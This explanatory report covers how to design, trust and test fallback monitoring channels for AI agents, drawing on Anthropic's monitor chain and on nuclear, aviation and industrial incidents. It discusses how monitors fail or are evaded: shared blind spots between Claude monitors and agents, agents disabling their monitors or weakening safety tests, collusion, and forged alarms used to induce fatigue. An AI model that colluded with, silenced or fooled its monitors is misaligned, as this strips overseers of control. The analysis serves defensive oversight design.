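Anthropic monitors its own staff's coding agents with several AI models, but they work in sequence. Its February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 describes a supervisor built on Claude Opus 4.5. For more than 90% of employees, the supervisor checked at least 10% of code edits and commands, and it raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifier then removed common kinds of false alarm, and another program built on Sonnet 4.5 summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. By August, according to ai.rud.is (2026), the number sent for human review had risen to about 50.

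The later models in this chain save people time, but they can't recover an attack that the supervisor missed, and they may discard some that it caught. If the supervisor catches 91% of attacks and the filter discards 10% of true alerts, the chain catches about 82%. The human researcher at the end of the chain seems to see mostly what the models have selected.

Anthropic tested the supervisor on four sets of simulated or edited transcripts. It caught 91% of 187 subtle attacks, all of 37 simple ones, 98% of another 46, and all five attacks that staff had written into real transcripts. It missed only about 18 attacks in total, too few to show reliably whether a second monitor would miss the same ones. Anthropic did not include the Sonnet filter in the test. A correction to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on a later model, similarly states that adversarial testing covered only one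 key component of the monitoring system.

Anthropic also ran several small tests of whether a Claude model acting as a monitor would overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) treats this as weak evidence, because the models could probably tell that the scenarios were artificial. Claude Opus 4.5 also did much of the grading. If Claude models share a blind spot, the monitor could miss a problem and the grader could then mark its answer as correct.

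### Shared weaknesses in training

Monitors and agents may also share weaknesses because developers train them in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven methods for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. It covers seven failure modes, including sudden jumps in capability, AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals, and collusion between systems.

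Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from an AI model's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's table, every condition that makes the first fail also makes the other two fail. A developer who used all three would therefore get little more protection than from the first alone.

Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, developers find and adjust the activations linked to traits such as honesty. Dung and Mai assign only one of the seven failure modes to both techniques, which is that a model may generalize dangerously from its safety training. They suggest more research on using the two together, although nobody has yet shown that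 debate works in a leading model.

Dung and Mai call this comparison exploratory. They based the ratings on argument rather than experiment, and some are debatable. They write that iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, may be prone to deception and collusion, but mark it as safe from both in their table. They also deliberately leave out monitoring, so the results don't show how two monitors would fail. But collusion and deception could affect a monitor too, especially one built from the same model as the agent.

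### What a non-AI source of evidence adds

A crude check that doesn't use a language model, such as the network traffic meter from the dependency audit, can be useful even if it misses most incidents. Suppose an AI monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions. Adding a second one that also misses 5%, with the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured, would reduce the joint miss rate to about 2.9%. A simple check whose errors are independent of the first monitor's could achieve the same joint rate while missing 58% of dangerous actions.

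Anthropic already uses some checks that don't depend on how an AI model interprets code or an agent's explanation of it. For example, when two of its machines should not be able to exchange network traffic, an automatic test confirms that they can't. The test can still be wrong, for instance if someone lists the wrong machines, but a language model misreading a transcript would not cause that error.

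Non-AI evidence can also show whether an AI monitor has searched all the relevant material. Anthropic used AI agents to search its cybersecurity tests because there was so much material and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The search missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic later widened it to about 481 million transcripts. A network record of which tests had reached the internet, if Anthropic had one, could have revealed the omission without anyone reading a transcript.

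The 58% figure is an average, and a simple check may catch nearly all incidents of one kind and none of another. A traffic meter, for example, would not detect an agent weakening a safety test. For incidents like that, the operator would still depend entirely on AI monitors that make the same mistakes, unless people also read a sample of the agent's work. At least part of that sample would need to be random, because a sample of only flagged transcripts would leave out everything the monitors had missed.

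## When should operators trust the fallback over the primary?

Operators should act on a fallback's alarm when ignoring it would, on average, do more harm than pausing. If a pause would do little harm and the harm it might prevent is serious, they should sometimes pause even when the alarm is probably false. The decision depends heavily on how likely the primary channel is to raise no alarm while real harm is under way.

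### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 runs of an AI agent, 100 are harmful. The fallback and the primary each raise an alarm in 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In the run the operator is watching, the fallback has raised an alarm and the primary has not.

If the primary is sound, the fallback catches 90 of the 100 harmful runs, and the primary misses a tenth of those, or nine. The fallback also flags 989 harmless runs that the primary does not, so when only the fallback flags a run, the chance of harm is nine in 998, or about 0.9%.

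Suppose something has silenced the primary in half of the harmful runs and in none of the harmless ones. This could happen if agents that do harm also tend to disable their monitors. The fallback alone then catches an average of 49.5 harmful runs, and the chance that a run flagged only by the fallback is harmful rises to about 4.8%.

| Runs per 100,000 in which only the fallback raises an alarm | Primary sound | Primary compromised in half of harmful runs |
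|---|---|---|
| Harm under way | 9 | 49.5 |
| No harm | 989 | 989 |
| Chance of harm | 0.9% | 4.8% |

Whether to pause then depends on cost. An operator should pause if:

P(harm) > cost of a pause / cost of a missed harm

If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a pause, the threshold is 2%. The operator should let the run continue if the primary is sound, but pause it in the second case, even though about 20 of every 21 such alarms would be false. With these figures, pausing becomes worthwhile once the primary is compromised in more than about 14% of harmful runs.

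If the primary also fails in half of the harmless runs, the chance of harm changes only slightly, to 4.7%, because even a working primary almost never raises an alert in those runs.

The calculation assumes that the two channels err independently once we know whether harm is under way, so a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely.

Operators can use the same figures to compare rules they might set in advance. In the table, each pause counts as 1 and each missed harm as 50.

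| Rule | Cost per 100,000 runs, primary sound | Cost per 100,000 runs, primary compromised in half of harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if both channels raise an alarm | 1,041 | 3,026 |
| Pause if the fallback raises an alarm | 1,589 | 1,589 |
| Pause if either raises an alarm | 2,137 | 2,358 |
| Pause if the primary raises an alarm | 1,589 | 3,794 |

Pausing only when both alarms go off gives the lowest loss while the primary is sound, but that loss almost triples when the primary is compromised. Following the fallback gives the same loss in both cases. If a missed harm were 1,000 times as bad as a pause, pausing on either alarm would give the lowest loss whether or not the primary was compromised.

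### Two kinds of sensor

Officers who watch for nuclear attack want a second channel to confirm the first, because acting on a false alarm could start a war. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system does this. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. Other hot objects can cause false satellite detections, but they are unlikely to produce a radar echo that looks like a missile in flight. The senators call this use of two different physical effects "dual phenomenology."

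In the worked example, if both channels raise an alarm and their errors are independent, the chance of harm is 89%. If their misses and their false alarms each have a correlation of 0.5, it is only 14%, because the same harmless events often trigger both channels. But when only the fallback raises an alarm, the same correlation leaves the chance of harm at 0.9% if the primary is sound and raises it from 4.8% to 8.7% if the primary is compromised.

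Confirmation also takes time. A land-based missile can reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and the radars detect it several minutes after the satellites do. A submarine-launched missile can arrive sooner. Until a missile would be in the radars' view, the lack of a radar detection doesn't show whether the attack is real.

### The NORAD false alarms

NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that warns of missile attack, collected data from all the sensors and sent its analysis to three other command centers, which also received data directly from some of the satellites and radars. NORAD's analysis was in effect their primary channel, and the direct data was a fallback.

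On November 9, 1979, a test scenario of a mass attack entered NORAD's live system by mistake, and the computers automatically passed it on. As Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the warning didn't look like a local fault because it appeared at more than one site. But the sites were all showing the same NORAD data, so their agreement wasn't evidence that the attack was real.

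The direct lines exposed the error. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that officers noticed inconsistencies within a minute. NORAD's screen showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but working radars had detected none. Officials concluded in less than six minutes that the attack wasn't real. Even so, fighters scrambled and the president's emergency command plane took off. According to the National Security Archive, Carter's national security adviser was about to call him when word came that the alarm was false.

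The false missile alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty 47-cent chip. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Early on June 3, a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles and then 200. Within about two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Minutes later the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's own screen, which received its data by another route, showed no missiles, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to everyone else.

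Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were seeing different numbers. But the incident lasted more than half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference after everyone had stopped believing the data, and a command plane in the Pacific took off as a result.

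According to the senators, the officer called the conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction by the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, finds this explanation far too generous and argues that officers gave too much weight to random numbers on a screen when their own sensor data showed no attack. The incident's slow ending supports this view, although surviving accounts disagree about some of the times.

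Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault by running the system in the same configuration. Bomber crews started their engines again. Strategic Air Command continued its alert for 13 minutes after the conference on the alarm ended.

Its duty officer had been following a rule to alert the crews at any sign of a missile attack. Under the new rule, the officer had to compare the direct sensor data with NORAD's first, under most conditions. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the line test so that it no longer resembled an attack report. *False Missile Alert* (1980), another Department of Defense memo from Brown to Carter, adds that NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software. These changes dealt with the known faults, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later found that false events had continued.

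Hart and Goldwater defended the order for bomber crews to start their engines, because the bombers would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and starting an engine didn't commit anyone to fighting. The crews could act on weak evidence because the step was easy to reverse. An operator can pause an AI system on weak evidence for the same reason.

### Stanislav Petrov

On the night of September 26, 1983, a Soviet computer reported that a satellite had detected a missile launch from the United States, followed by several more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command center, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

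*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, which resemble the steps in the worked example. Petrov thought a surprise attack was unlikely, so the starting probability was low. A real attack would have involved far more missiles, so the evidence fitted an attack poorly. The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier and was known for false alarms.

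Operators at Petrov's center could also check the picture from the satellites' sensors, which did not confirm a launch. The picture and the alarm came from the same satellites, so they were not fully independent. But an investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting, and the picture had not gone through the faulty part. A fallback can share equipment with the primary and still help if it avoids the faulty step.

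Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radar showed nothing unusual. This was reassuring only once enough time had passed, because the radars would have detected real missiles some minutes after the satellites did.

Podvig thinks popular accounts exaggerate the danger when they credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. The computer had already sent the alarm up a chain of higher command centers, which would probably have recognized it as false. At most, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which allowed a launch order to pass through the system but did not launch anything. It would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but several other safeguards could have prevented a war if he had made a mistake.

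### The Überlingen collision

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet, and an air traffic controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart. As a fallback, each plane carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems imminent, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

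The controller noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German inquiry, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the order, and the Tupolev kept descending. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, so both planes were descending at the same time.

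The controller did not know what TCAS had ordered. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 23 seconds after the TCAS order, but the controller missed the message because other transmissions partly covered it. The BFU recommended equipment that would send TCAS orders to controllers automatically. Similarly, an AI developer should make sure the people watching the primary know when a fallback has paused an agent, or they may restart it.

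The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for their choice. Their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a backup to air traffic control. International rules let pilots use their own judgment and did not cover a conflict between TCAS and a controller. The BFU called the rules incomplete and partly contradictory.

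It proposed a single rule: pilots should follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots have too little time to consult anyone, and TCAS coordinates its first orders to the two planes, so one crew can defeat the system by doing the opposite of what it was told. TCAS also gives an order only when normal separation has failed or is about to, so the order is evidence that the controller's plan isn't working. Similarly, a lone fallback alarm in the worked example deserves more weight when the primary is often compromised.

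International rules now put TCAS above the controller, according to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on a pilot training site. We can't tell from this collision how often pilots obey TCAS. One crew began responding to it within about two seconds, and the other never complied. The BFU asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) to improve training so that pilots would trust the system, and to make sure all crews responded the same way.

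The primary channel was also in much worse condition than the pilots could have known. Technicians had put the Zurich radar into a fallback mode that switched off a visual collision warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller did not know the warning was off, and nothing on the screen showed this. The main telephone lines were also down for the same work, and the backup phone system had a fault. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through to Zurich.

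The Zurich controller sounded normal to the Tupolev's crew. People who receive information from a primary channel often can't tell how well it is working, which is a strong reason to decide in advance when the fallback overrides it.

### XL Airways flight 888T

Majority voting among sensors is also a precedence rule, and it failed on XL Airways Germany flight 888T. On November 27, 2008, the crew were checking an Airbus A320 near Perpignan, France, before returning it to its owner. The plane had three sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. If that angle becomes too large, the wing loses lift and the plane stalls.

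Workers had rinsed the plane without properly covering the sensors, and water got into at least two of them. According to BEA, the French accident investigation agency, sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving while the plane was in level flight at about 32,000 feet. They had frozen in similar positions, so the plane's system accepted their matching readings and rejected those of the third sensor, which was still working.

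The crew did not know that ice had blocked two sensors. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* explains that the crew kept slowing down to test the stall protection, which did not activate when it should have because of the blocked sensors. The plane stalled and crashed, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that investigators also blamed the crew's lack of training for such check flights, and that the crew did the test at a fairly low altitude.

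The vote failed because the same water disabled two sensors and left them with similar readings. It would have worked if only one sensor had failed, or if two had failed in different ways. A frozen sensor is also hard to notice in level flight, when the angle hardly changes. The stored rotor speeds at Natanz looked normal for the same reason. Operators could guard against this by checking that a reading changes when it should, such as when a plane slows down or an agent starts a new task.

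An AI operator could make a similar mistake by dismissing one alarm because two other monitors are silent. If the monitors' errors were as correlated as those Hossain and colleagues measured for leading models, the two silent monitors would count as only about 1.3 independent votes, and as no more than one if both read the same falsified log.

### A fixed rule or judgment on the spot?

The best argument for a fixed rule is speed. The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds between the TCAS order and the collision, and they spent some of that time discussing which order to follow. A rule also lets people train for a conflict and makes their actions predictable to those coordinating with them.

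A rule can also protect a decision from people who would prefer to continue. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of deciding whether the country was under attack from the job of responding. Military officers and civilian officials agreed, although nobody had studied the question in much depth. An AI developer could likewise have someone other than the researcher who needs the results decide whether an alarm is false.

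The main argument against fixed rules is that the people who write them can't foresee every failure. On June 6, 1980, crews went to their bombers under Strategic Air Command's rule while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project suggests that officers would have benefited from a checklist option for distrusting the system when they couldn't explain its strange behavior. Hart and Goldwater also doubted that a checklist could cover every scenario.

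Judgment seems to work better when people have time and an independent source to check. Petrov, the usual example in favor of judgment, had several minutes, a second view of the event and a good understanding of the system's weaknesses. The Tupolev's crew also used their judgment, but they chose the wrong channel. They had seconds, a small TCAS display and a controller who told them the other plane was on their right when it was on their left.

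An operator can use a fixed rule for the first, reversible step and leave later decisions to people. A fallback alarm would pause an agent automatically, and staff would then decide whether to restart it, undo its work or shut it down for good. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similar, although it lets staff dismiss a false alarm before the pause. Even the BFU's rule for pilots lets them use their judgment when obeying it would endanger the plane.

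The rule should specify which channel to trust for each kind of alarm, rather than always favoring the fallback. Trusting the fallback meant dismissing an alarm during the false missile warnings of November 1979 and June 1980, but it would have meant obeying one before the 2002 mid-air collision at Überlingen. If a network traffic meter detects a huge data transfer, operators should probably trust it over a monitor that reads the AI's written reasoning and reports nothing. But if that monitor finds an agent planning to weaken a safety test, operators shouldn't dismiss the finding just because the meter reads normal, since the meter can't detect such a plan.

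### Alarm fatigue and over-trust

People who receive many false alarms may stop responding to real ones. In his 1980 memo, Brown told Carter that he wanted to make sure repeated false alarms did not "cause a real alarm to be ignored." Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings in 18 months, or about seven a day. Another 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to the next level of conference, and none led to the highest.

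This process probably helped by separating routine readings from serious ones. Most conferences involved only duty officers, and senior commanders joined when the evidence justified it. An AI developer could similarly have a small team quickly check weak alarms, and page senior staff only for stronger ones.

Soviet officers had even more reason to doubt their equipment. Podvig describes a malfunction in the mid-1970s that sent about thirty missile command centers a false order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed; the others recognized the order as a mistake. He lists the operators' low opinion of their warning systems among the factors that reduced the risk of accidental war. The same skepticism could be dangerous for an AI developer, because a fallback won't work if staff routinely ignore it.

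In the worked example, the fallback raises 1,089 alarms per 100,000 runs, and only 90 are real. If fatigue led staff to ignore half of its alarms at random, they would act on only 45 of the 100 harmful runs, and the total cost would rise from 1,589 to about 3,295. A quieter fallback that catches only 60% of harmful runs but has a false alarm rate of 0.1% would have a total cost of 2,160 if staff acted on every alarm. That is more than 1,589, but the quieter fallback would still be the better choice if staff kept acting on its alarms and ignored half of the other's.

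Over-trust is the opposite error, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. In June 1980, officers who had sensor data still acted on NORAD's numbers. At Überlingen, the controller didn't know that a warning system was off. The A320's crew kept slowing down because they expected the plane to protect itself. The controller and the crew needed to know that a protection was unavailable, but they had no indication that it was. An AI developer's dashboard should therefore distinguish a monitor that has found nothing from one that isn't running.

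A person can have both problems at once. Someone who has dismissed 20 false alarms from a fallback may trust the primary's silence more each time, without any new evidence that the primary works. A record of which channel was right in each disagreement would give staff better evidence than their memory of recent alarms. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record false messages caused by its own equipment.

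### Forged alarms

An attacker who can forge fallback alarms can exploit any rule that gives those alarms priority. The simplest attack is to use false alarms to stop useful work repeatedly. A more dangerous one is to raise false alarms until operators ignore the channel, then do the real damage.

In the worked example, an attacker who wants operators to stop pausing wouldn't need to forge many alarms. If the primary is compromised in half of the harmful runs, a lone fallback alarm means a 4.8% chance of harm. If the attacker forged alarms in another 1.5% of harmless runs, that chance would fall just below 2%, and operators who followed the cost rule would stop pausing. Operators should investigate a sudden rise in false alarms as a possible attack before they decide to tolerate more of them.

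The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 were accidents, but they show how a forgery might work. The 1979 scenario was convincing because people had designed it to look like a real attack. After the 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater asked whether officers could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. They had noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone knew the data were wrong. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project warns that training officers to expect forgeries could also lead them to mistake an ordinary fault for a deliberate attack.

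The best defense is a second kind of evidence that the forger doesn't control. Officers had this in 1979 from the direct sensor lines, and an AI operator might use a network record to check an alarm about data leaving the company. Authentication, discussed earlier for military messages, can show that an alarm came from the right monitor but not that the monitor is correct. It would not have exposed NORAD's false alarms, because they did come from NORAD.

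### Why stopping needs less proof than resuming

When wrongly running an agent would be much worse than wrongly pausing it, operators should pause on weak evidence and restart only on strong evidence. If the threshold is a 2% chance of harm, an operator should pause the agent when the risk is above 2% and resume only when it is below. It can therefore be right to obey a stop message that is probably mistaken, but an operator should obey a resume message only if it leaves them at least 98% confident that the agent is safe.

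A pause gives the operator time to gather that evidence. Suppose the chance of harm is 4.8% and the operator runs a third check, which is independent of the other two and as accurate as the fallback. If it finds nothing, the chance of harm falls to about 0.5%, and the operator can resume. If it also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 82%. The check must look for the suspected harm directly. Rerunning the primary would add little, because whatever kept it from raising an alarm may still be affecting it.

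Operators also need a full explanation of the alarm before restarting, which OpenAI did not have when it resumed its evaluations in July 2026. A message saying only that the system is working again does not explain the alarm.

Soviet nuclear procedure applied the same principle, requiring more proof when a mistake would do more harm. Podvig notes that the preliminary command did not need an especially high level of proof, because it launched nothing. The launch order could not be undone, so the leadership would wait for confirmed explosions before giving it.

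However, stopping an agent that helps run a hospital's computers or defend a network could do serious damage if it happened at the wrong moment. If a needless pause did a fifth as much damage as a missed harm, the threshold for pausing would be 20%, and a lone fallback alarm in the worked example would no longer justify a pause. The operator could instead limit the agent to its essential tasks until a second source confirmed the alarm.

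## How are fallback channels tested and rehearsed?

Engineers regularly test fallback equipment to find hidden faults, and organizations hold drills to check whether their staff can use it. AI developers have begun to automate their equipment tests but have published very little about staff drills.

### Why idle equipment fails unseen

Operators use a primary channel all day and soon notice many of its faults, but a fallback may sit idle for months. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* distinguishes safe failures, which may shut down a plant needlessly, from dangerous ones, which may stop the safety system from working when needed. A needless shutdown is obvious, but a dangerous failure that the equipment can't diagnose by itself stays hidden until a proof test or an emergency.

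Suppose a fallback develops hidden faults at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per hour, and a proof test every T hours finds and fixes them all. At time t after a test, the chance that the fallback has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), or roughly λt when that number is small. The chance rises almost in a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. An emergency could come at any point in between, so the average is half the peak:

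Average chance of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

If λ is 0.00001 per hour, the fallback develops a fault about once every 11 years. A yearly test (T = 8,760 hours) gives an average chance of failure of about 4.4%, and a monthly test (T = 730) about 0.4%. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses this formula for equipment that is needed no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as it is tested. It also assumes that repairs take little time compared with the gap between tests.

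An AI developer's alerts probably break much more often than a valve does, because people keep changing the software around them. If a change silently breaks an alert once every 100 days on average, monthly tests would leave it broken about 15% of the time, weekly tests 3.5% and daily tests 0.5%. An automated test can easily run every day, and it can also run after every change.

### What partial tests miss

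Many tests check only part of the equipment. A plant might move an emergency valve slightly to show that it isn't stuck, without testing whether it would close fully. Faults the test can't find build up until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment.

Yokogawa, a company that makes industrial control systems, splits the formula in two to allow for this. If a test finds a share C of the dangerous faults, and the equipment stays in service for a lifetime L, then:

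Average chance of failure on demand ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

The table uses the same λ as before and a lifetime of ten years.

| Share of faults the test finds | Yearly test | Monthly test |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 8.3% | 4.7% |

A monthly test that misses a tenth of the faults is slightly worse than a complete test once a year. Testing more often than monthly barely helps, because almost all the remaining risk comes from faults the test never finds.

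Two fallbacks are less likely to be broken at the same time if staff test them at different times of year, because each is most likely to be broken just before its test. If they fail independently and staff test both on the same day each year, both will be broken about 0.26% of the time (λ²T²/3). Testing them six months apart reduces this to 0.16% (5λ²T²/24). *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, includes staggered tests among its extensions to the basic formulas. Staggering also makes it less likely that one tired technician will make the same mistake on both.

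### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 people. The well had a blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed meant to seal it. If the rig lost power, communications and hydraulic pressure, an automatic "deadman" system would close a pair of blades to cut the drillpipe and seal the well. Either of two control pods, blue and yellow, could trigger the blades.

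The CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that both pods had hidden faults. Bad wiring in the blue pod probably gave a false signal that the rig had lost power and communications. The pod then ran on its battery, waiting for the hydraulic pressure to drop too, until the battery went flat. In the yellow pod, a valve was wired so that its two electric coils worked against each other, which should have kept it shut. But one of the pod's other batteries had probably failed too, and the CSB wrote that the two faults "fortuitously cancelled each other out", because only one coil received power and the valve opened.

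The pod faults probably didn't cause the spill. The CSB thinks the blades closed that night, but the pipe had buckled off-center, so they punctured it instead of cutting through it. Other investigators had suggested different sequences of events, and the CSB could not rule out all of them. Still, nobody on the rig knew that a safety system with two redundant pods had ended up depending on a lucky combination of faults.

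Each week the crew tested the blowout preventer by closing its blades with a low-pressure control. The deadman system used a high-pressure control, and no rule required the crew to test that control or the deadman system itself. The manufacturer's procedure for checking rebuilt valves was to power each coil separately and then both together. The miswired valve would have passed the first two checks and failed the third. The CSB found no record that anyone had done these checks.

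US rules now require a test of the whole deadman system on an offshore well's blowout preventer, but the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) warned that this test could miss faults in individual modules. The system's control pods contain four electronic modules in total, and the test succeeds if any one of them works. To find a faulty module, testers would have to check each one separately, as the manufacturer does at the factory. An AI developer has the same problem if either of two monitors can page the on-call engineer. A successful test page shows only that at least one monitor works, so testers need to test each monitor with the other switched off.

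The CSB found another misleading test when it investigated the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. Technicians had checked a high-level alarm by pushing its float up with a metal rod when they should have raised the liquid, and this hid a defect in the float. The equivalent mistake with an AI monitor would be to send a test message straight to the engineer's phone, which tests only the phone. Putting a suspicious action into a test agent's log would check the whole path from log to engineer.

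### Buncefield

At the Buncefield oil depot north of London, a proof test disabled the fallback it was meant to check. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by two British regulators, Tank 912 was filling with petrol early on December 11, 2005, when its level gauge stuck. The tank's three alarms relied on that gauge, so none of them sounded. The fallback, an independent switch near the top of the tank, should have shut off the flow, but it failed too. More than 250,000 liters of petrol spilled before the vapor exploded. The explosion injured over 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

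The switch had a lever for testing. Technicians raised it to simulate a full tank, then had to return it to horizontal and padlock it there, because otherwise it could drop to a lower position that disabled the switch. The installer apparently thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so it never fitted one. After each test, technicians left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

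If each test has a 1% chance of leaving the equipment disabled until the next test, the average chance of failure rises by one percentage point, however often the tests take place. In the earlier example, the figure for monthly tests would rise from 0.4% to 1.4%. The remedy is a separate check, preferably by a second person, that the equipment is back in service.

Staff at Buncefield had plenty of warning that the primary gauge was unreliable, because it had stuck 14 times in just over three months. They usually just freed it, and the site's defect log recorded none of these failures. Several supervisors also believed that a red emergency stop button on the control screen worked, but it had never been connected to anything, and the maintenance company had never tested it. The Competent Authority notes that auditors had checked whether safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them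 or whether they were effective.

### The Hawaii missile alert

On January 13, 2018, a drill in Hawaii sent a live missile alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives a minute-by-minute account from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation.

The night supervisor at the state's emergency agency decided to run a surprise drill for the day shift as it took over. The day supervisor misunderstood and wasn't there to oversee it. The recorded message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included "this is not a drill". One officer later wrote that he had heard only the second phrase. He chose a live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together, then clicked yes at 8:07 a.m. on a confirmation prompt that had the same wording for live alerts and tests.

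His own phone sounded the alert a minute later, and by 8:10 the agency had told the governor and the military that there was no missile. But the public didn't receive a correction through the same alert systems until 8:45. At 8:12 the agency canceled the alert, which stopped further transmissions but didn't tell people who had already received it that it was false. The agency posted on social media at 8:20. The governor took four more minutes to share the post because he didn't know his Twitter password. Staff didn't start discussing a second alert until 8:27, and then they called the federal emergency agency to ask which category to use.

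Hawaii's emergency management agency had practiced sending alerts many times but had no procedure for retracting one. AP's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018) reports that the agency held six missile drills in the eight days before the false alert, far more than other emergency agencies do. The FCC concluded that frequent drills without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, recommended holding drills in a closed test system, requiring a second person to approve major alerts, and sending corrections over the same channels as the original alert.

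An AI developer that drills only its stop command could end up in the same position. If someone stops the wrong agents, or stops them during a drill that others think is real, staff will need to know how to tell everyone affected and restart the agents safely.

### Skills that fade

People also get worse at tasks they rarely do, though not all skills fade equally. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation turned off. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing a failed instrument.

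An engineer who remembers how to press a stop button can easily forget which agents are running, which of them share credentials, and what else will break if they stop. A drill that ends when someone finds the button would not test that knowledge, which is the hardest part to remember.

Some people also need much longer than others to take over from automation. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and were slower when they had been reading. A developer that plans around the average response time may therefore find that the engineer on call is far too slow.

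### Nuclear exercises and deliberate failures

US nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise every two years, with smaller drills in between. Staff have 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the signs are available, and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission measures how often staff make these classifications and notifications, and recommendations for protecting the public, correctly and on time. A plant that scores below 90% over two years gets closer scrutiny. The rules also require plants to vary the scenarios so that staff don't anticipate what comes next.

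Large internet companies cause real failures in their own systems to test them. Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service, usually during working hours, when engineers are available to fix problems. Google holds an annual disaster exercise that lasts several days and tests people as well as machines. In one exercise, staff discovered that they didn't know how to get emergency spending approved for generator fuel. Engineers in these exercises typically measure how long it takes to detect and repair a failure, and whether customers notice.

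Drills prepare people best for the failures they include. In October 2021, Facebook and its sister services were offline for about six hours after a maintenance command disconnected the company's data centers from one another. Facebook had often practiced losing a data center or a whole region, and said this helped it bring services back without overloading them. But it had never practiced losing the network that linked all its data centers. Its out-of-band network failed too, so engineers had to go to the data centers in person, as Rogers's engineers did the following year.

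### Do drills improve performance?

Much of the best evidence on rehearsal comes from hospitals, where rare emergencies happen often enough for researchers to count the results. Draycott and colleagues (2008) studied a hospital in Bristol, England, that began requiring staff to practice every year for shoulder dystocia, in which a baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth and staff have only minutes to free it. The share of affected babies who were injured fell from 9.3% to 2.3%. Other changes at the hospital could explain part of the improvement, because the study only compared the periods before and after the training began.

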